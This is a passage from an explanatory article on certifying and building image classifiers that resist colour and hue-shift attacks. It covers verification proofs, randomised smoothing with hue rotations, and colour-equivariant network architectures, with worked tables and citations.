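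| Traffic signs, fully connected | 5.5° | 46° | 139° | 143° |
| The same, trained on hue-shifted pictures | 5.5° | 47° | 144° | 148° |

These are averages over 200 pictures, and each proof rules out only one randomly chosen wrong label. The shift needed to reach any wrong label would usually be smaller. The CIFAR-10 networks were also only 60% to 70% accurate. Training on recoloured traffic signs widened the proven range by only about 6°, perhaps because the ordinary network already tolerated large shifts.

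Proofs for larger networks take a long time. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022) introduced VeeP, which uses earlier steps to predict the largest interval it can prove next. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, VeeP proved 99% of the range up to the nearest known failure, taking an average of 27.5 minutes per picture. Repeatedly halving the intervals covered 62% in 59 minutes. On a version of AlexNet for ImageNet, VeeP reached 78% in 40.6 minutes. At the CIFAR-10 speed, certifying the test set of 10,000 pictures would take one GPU about 190 days.

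Randomised smoothing is an alternative that relies on voting. As *TSS* (2020) explains, the method classifies many randomly altered copies of a picture, returns the most common label, and calculates a guarantee from the votes. Ordinary smoothing adds pixel noise, which cannot cover the large pixel changes caused by recolouring. For hue, a developer could instead shift each copy by a random angle. If the angles follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and one label wins a share p of the votes, that label is safe against any shift smaller than

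σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 30° and p = 0.9, the guarantee extends to about 38°. Because p is an estimate from a limited number of copies, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

*GSmooth* (2022) describes the earlier deterministic methods as unsatisfactory on realistic datasets and notes that smoothing had been limited to simple transformations. A hue shift should be one of these, since two successive shifts equal one larger shift. *General Lipschitz* (2023) extends smoothing to combinations such as gamma and contrast changes, using up to 1,000 altered copies of each picture.

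Neither kind of proof makes the underlying network more robust, although the smoothed classifier built from it can be more robust. A proof also covers only the change it was calculated for, so a proof for hue shifts gives no guarantee against ColorFool, which can shift the colours of the sky and the grass by different amounts.

### Networks with hue shifts built in

A network can also be designed to treat hue shifts in a fixed way, without learning this from examples. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) applies the same filter at several hue rotations. It describes a hue shift as a rotation of RGB colours around the diagonal from black to white. With three steps of 120°, each step moves the red value to green, green to blue, and blue to red.

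Suppose a filter measures redness as the red value minus the average of green and blue. Its rotated copies measure greenness and blueness in the same way. The table shows their responses to the burnt orange at each step:

| Hue shift | Pixel (R, G, B) | Redness | Greenness | Blueness | Largest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200, 80, 40 | 140 | −40 | −100 | 140 |
| 120° | 40, 200, 80 | −100 | 140 | −40 | 140 |
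| 240° | 80, 40, 200 | −40 | −100 | 140 | 140 |

The three responses are equivariant, which means they change predictably with the hue. Here, the same three numbers move one place to the right with each step. The largest response is invariant because it does not change.

An equivariant network can keep all three responses to the end and use their positions to tell an orange object from a green one. An attacker may then still be able to change its label by shifting the hue. If the network keeps only the largest response at the end, these three hue shifts cannot change its label, but it also cannot distinguish two classes that differ only by one of them.

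This drawback matters most where colour identifies the class. *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* (2026) notes that colour is more important for fine-grained visual tasks. A network trained from scratch on flowers lost most of its accuracy without colour, so full hue invariance could reduce accuracy considerably there. It should do less harm than converting pictures to grey, however, because an invariant network can still use the difference in hue between a flower's petals and its centre. For trucks or house numbers, the loss of accuracy would probably be small.

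Three steps also leave gaps that an attacker can use, since a network invariant to shifts of 120° may still fail at 60°. Adding more steps helps, but rotating around the RGB diagonal by other angles can produce colours outside the gamut. Rotating pure red by 60° gives (170, 170, −85). Clipping changes this to (170, 170, 0), a dark yellow, and rotating back by 60° then does not restore pure red.

*Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) identifies this loss as the reason the earlier design is only approximately equivariant. Its method instead shifts the input image's hue in HSL, which always gives a valid colour, and processes the shifted copies together. On handwritten digits with shifted hues, the new networks did about as well as ordinary ones on hues seen in training and better on unseen hues. Digits are an easy test, though, because their colour does not help identify them.

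Saturation and lightness are harder to handle than hue because they have end points. If a shift pushes two different saturations past 1, clipping makes them equal, and no reverse shift can separate them. *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* represents each range as a loop, so that shifts wrap around as they do for hue. This makes the network exactly equivariant to shifts in hue, saturation and luminance, and the paper reports better image classification and segmentation.

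Exact equivariance holds only for colour shifts that apply equally to the whole picture. ReColorAdv can move reds and blues in different directions, and Natural Color Fool can change how strongly a picture's colours vary together. A network that ignores every uniform hue shift could still misclassify pictures altered in these ways, so it would also need training or testing against more flexible colour changes.
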